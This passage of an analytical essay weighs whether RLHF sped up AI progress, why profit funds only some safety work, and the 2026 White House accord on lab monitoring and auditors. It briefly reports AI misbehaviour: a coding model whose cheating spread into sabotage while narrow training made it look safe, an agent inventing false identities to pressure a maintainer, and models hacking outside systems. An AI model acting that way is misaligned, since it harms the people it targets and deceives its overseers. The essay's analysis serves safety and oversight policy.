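ChatGPT's launch was a small example of an overhang, since it revealed several years of progress to the public at once. This supports Christiano's argument, because a later discovery would have revealed even more.

But the early start hasn't led to calm, steady growth. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026. 凤凰网 reported in October that Alphabet had contractual commitments of more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. AI models have also improved rapidly. Newsroom America reported that, in the first version of a test by the independent evaluator METR, the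 length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, measured by how long the tasks take people. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Growth might have been even faster after a late start, as Christiano's theory predicts, but nobody can observe that alternative. A late boom might have lacked data centres, which take longer to build than the few weeks investors need to change their minds. 凤凰网 reported that Meta had more than $800 billion in commitments, nearly half of them for data-centre leases that had not yet started. If buildings and power supplies limit progress, a later start would have gained more time than Christiano expected.

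Another reader objected that people could also use the extra time to agree not to rush. Christiano's argument assumes that they wouldn't.

### Did later safety research need RLHF?

Christiano never expected simple RLHF to be enough. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to show that the basic method was practical so that people would start fixing its deeper flaws.

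Several proposed fixes, including debate and recursive reward modelling, learn a reward from expensive human judgments, as RLHF does. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges who is right. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained on human feedback help people judge the next system. Christiano thought that building RLHF, the simple version, also taught researchers how to make complicated plans work, which they could not learn from theory.

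He later conceded that the timing was wrong. Most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but was "off by about 2 orders of magnitude". Researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on methods that worked with small ones. He considered this the most compelling argument that his work had little impact.

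Developers later used AI feedback and rubrics, which extend the same idea, but it is still hard to get AI to help judge work that has no clear right answer. Newsroom America describes two tests of this by METR. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI assistant can be helpful without judging better than a person, so these results don't rule out debate, but they suggest that the research RLHF was meant to make possible is far from finished.

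### Working close to the danger

Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to posing a real risk. Recent experience strongly supports this. MacDiarmid and colleagues needed a capable coding model to see cheating spread into sabotage, and AISI could not have learned from GPT-3 how an agent invents false identities to pressure a software maintainer.

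The amount of safety research lost to faster AI development depends on whether researchers' output rises with model capability or with time. Suppose they produce 10 useful safety results a week in the early years and 100 a week when dangerous systems are near. If output rises with model capability, an eight-week acceleration removes eight early weeks and 80 results. If output rises with time, it removes the last eight weeks and 800 results. Experiments on real models fit the first case better. Training new researchers and passing laws fit the second, because faster model development doesn't speed them up.

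Christiano was referring to the first case when he wrote that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style surge of attention to AI by a week did no major harm, because little work on reducing AI's risks was happening each week in 2018.

Faster progress also shortens the period just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety research is especially valuable. METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI doing AI research. At twice the speed, a stage of development that once took a year would take six months, or four to nine months across that range. Researchers therefore have less time to study each system, though the systems are more realistic.

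AI could speed up safety research too. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike calculated that if automated alignment work would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%, which developers could afford. Delay is a more serious problem because, Leike wrote, if alignment research fell behind, the world would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem.

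Companies must also act on what their researchers find. On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### What the spending figures can't show

Habryka's $10 billion now looks small compared with big tech's spending on AI. Morales (2026) reported that total in July in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. By late October, five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). The $3 trillion includes decades-long leases, and some of it is for Meta's consumer hardware or for content that Alphabet and Amazon license.

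These figures don't show RLHF's share. If ChatGPT were responsible for 1% of the four companies' capital spending in 2026, that would be about $7 billion; 10% would be $73 billion. Christiano would give RLHF almost none of the credit and Habryka at least half, so RLHF's share for that year could be anything from almost nothing to $37 billion or more. Better base models, coding tools and verifiable rewards also attracted money during these years, and the companies don't publish what they would have spent without each of them.

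RLHF probably sped up the arrival of AGI by a matter of weeks, since even the more worried of the two men put the effect in that range. His estimate is an informed guess that only roughly accounts for fiercer competition between companies. If ChatGPT made companies permanently less willing to slow down together, that could matter more than AGI arriving weeks sooner.

### Why profit pays for only some safety work

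Those who call RLHF an alignment windfall hope that commercial incentives will lead companies to fund safety work. RLHF's success supports that hope only for work that customers will also notice and pay for.

Suppose a company has two hypothetical projects that cost $10 million each. The first makes its chatbot more helpful, which brings in $15 million and prevents $5 million of harm to outsiders. The second makes its agents less likely to deceive people in rare situations, which brings in $1 million and prevents $40 million of harm to outsiders.

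| Invented project | Cost | Company's gain | Harm avoided | Net profit | Net social benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful chatbot | $10m | $15m | $5m | $5m | $10m |
| Fewer rare deceptions | $10m | $1m | $40m | −$9m | $31m |

A company that cares only about profit funds the first project and rejects the second, even though the second does three times as much good. The second project loses the company $9 million no matter how profitable the first becomes. Higher profits give the company more money that it could spend on unprofitable safety work, but it could also spend that money on more chips.

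Work on how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, or on stopping it from acquiring power it doesn't need, often resembles the second project. Customers rarely see the benefit. Some of the best results would help everyone, and Leike argued that companies should share progress on alignment freely for that reason. But a company that gives a discovery to its rivals pays the whole cost of the research and loses any advantage the discovery would have given it.

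This explains why companies would spend too little on such work. They would still spend something, because some employees and founders care about safety for its own sake and a good reputation helps with recruitment. But the financial pressure is enormous. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone its own share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

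### Making companies pay for the rest

The most direct remedy is a rule that applies to every competitor. Suppose two companies each earn 100, and a safety measure costs 10. If only one adopts it, and slower or costlier answers drive away customers worth another 30, that company is left with 60 and its rival may have 130, so neither will go first. If a law requires both to adopt the measure, neither loses customers to the other and each keeps 90. Leike thought companies would need this enforcement before they could afford large alignment taxes.

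Such a rule works only where a government can enforce it, so a foreign developer may still undercut both companies. Regulators also need something they can measure, but a rule that required good scores on chat tests would reward the narrow safety training that made MacDiarmid's model look safe.

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions but makes them pay when those precautions fail. No company could pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $2 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $20 billion. Even a perfect court would give it only a fifth of the proper incentive. Requiring insurance could help, but insurers can go bankrupt too. Courts are better suited to smaller harms that victims can trace, and the families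 suing OpenAI are finding even those difficult to prove.

Buyers can also demand safety. Volvo spent decades persuading drivers to value crumple zones and airbags, and a bank could refuse to buy an agent without independent test results. This pressure works best when a failure would hurt the buyer. But buyers and investors react mainly to flaws they can see. Alphabet briefly lost about $100 billion in value in 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error, while a hidden flaw in an agent costs its developer nothing until somebody finds it.

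Outside auditors could uncover such flaws if they get enough access and can report what they find. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable if one accepts the argument about acceleration. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on a question where, as METR stressed, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

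### The White House accord

The United States is now relying on companies to adopt several of these remedies voluntarily. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should oversee all three and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

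At first the accord had no deadlines. Companies and officials agreed some on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
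| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company could meet the December deadlines without making any model safer. It has to hire an auditor by then, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only a goal. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so some standards may be stricter than others.

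The voluntary accord was the main federal response to a series of AI incidents, but it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Three years earlier, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) similarly called that administration's voluntary agreements an "important bridge to government action".

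Those incidents seem to have influenced the accord. Companies must try to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such cases. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the December plans must cover the same danger. The companies are therefore promising to work on a problem that had already embarrassed them and that they had good commercial reasons to fix. A better test would be a safety problem that the public hasn't noticed and that is expensive to solve.

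The accord also doesn't restrain companies that haven't signed it, such as Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers. A signatory that delayed a profitable model because of an auditor's warning could lose customers to them, or to another signatory with a less strict auditor. The accord doesn't limit how quickly anyone may build more powerful systems.
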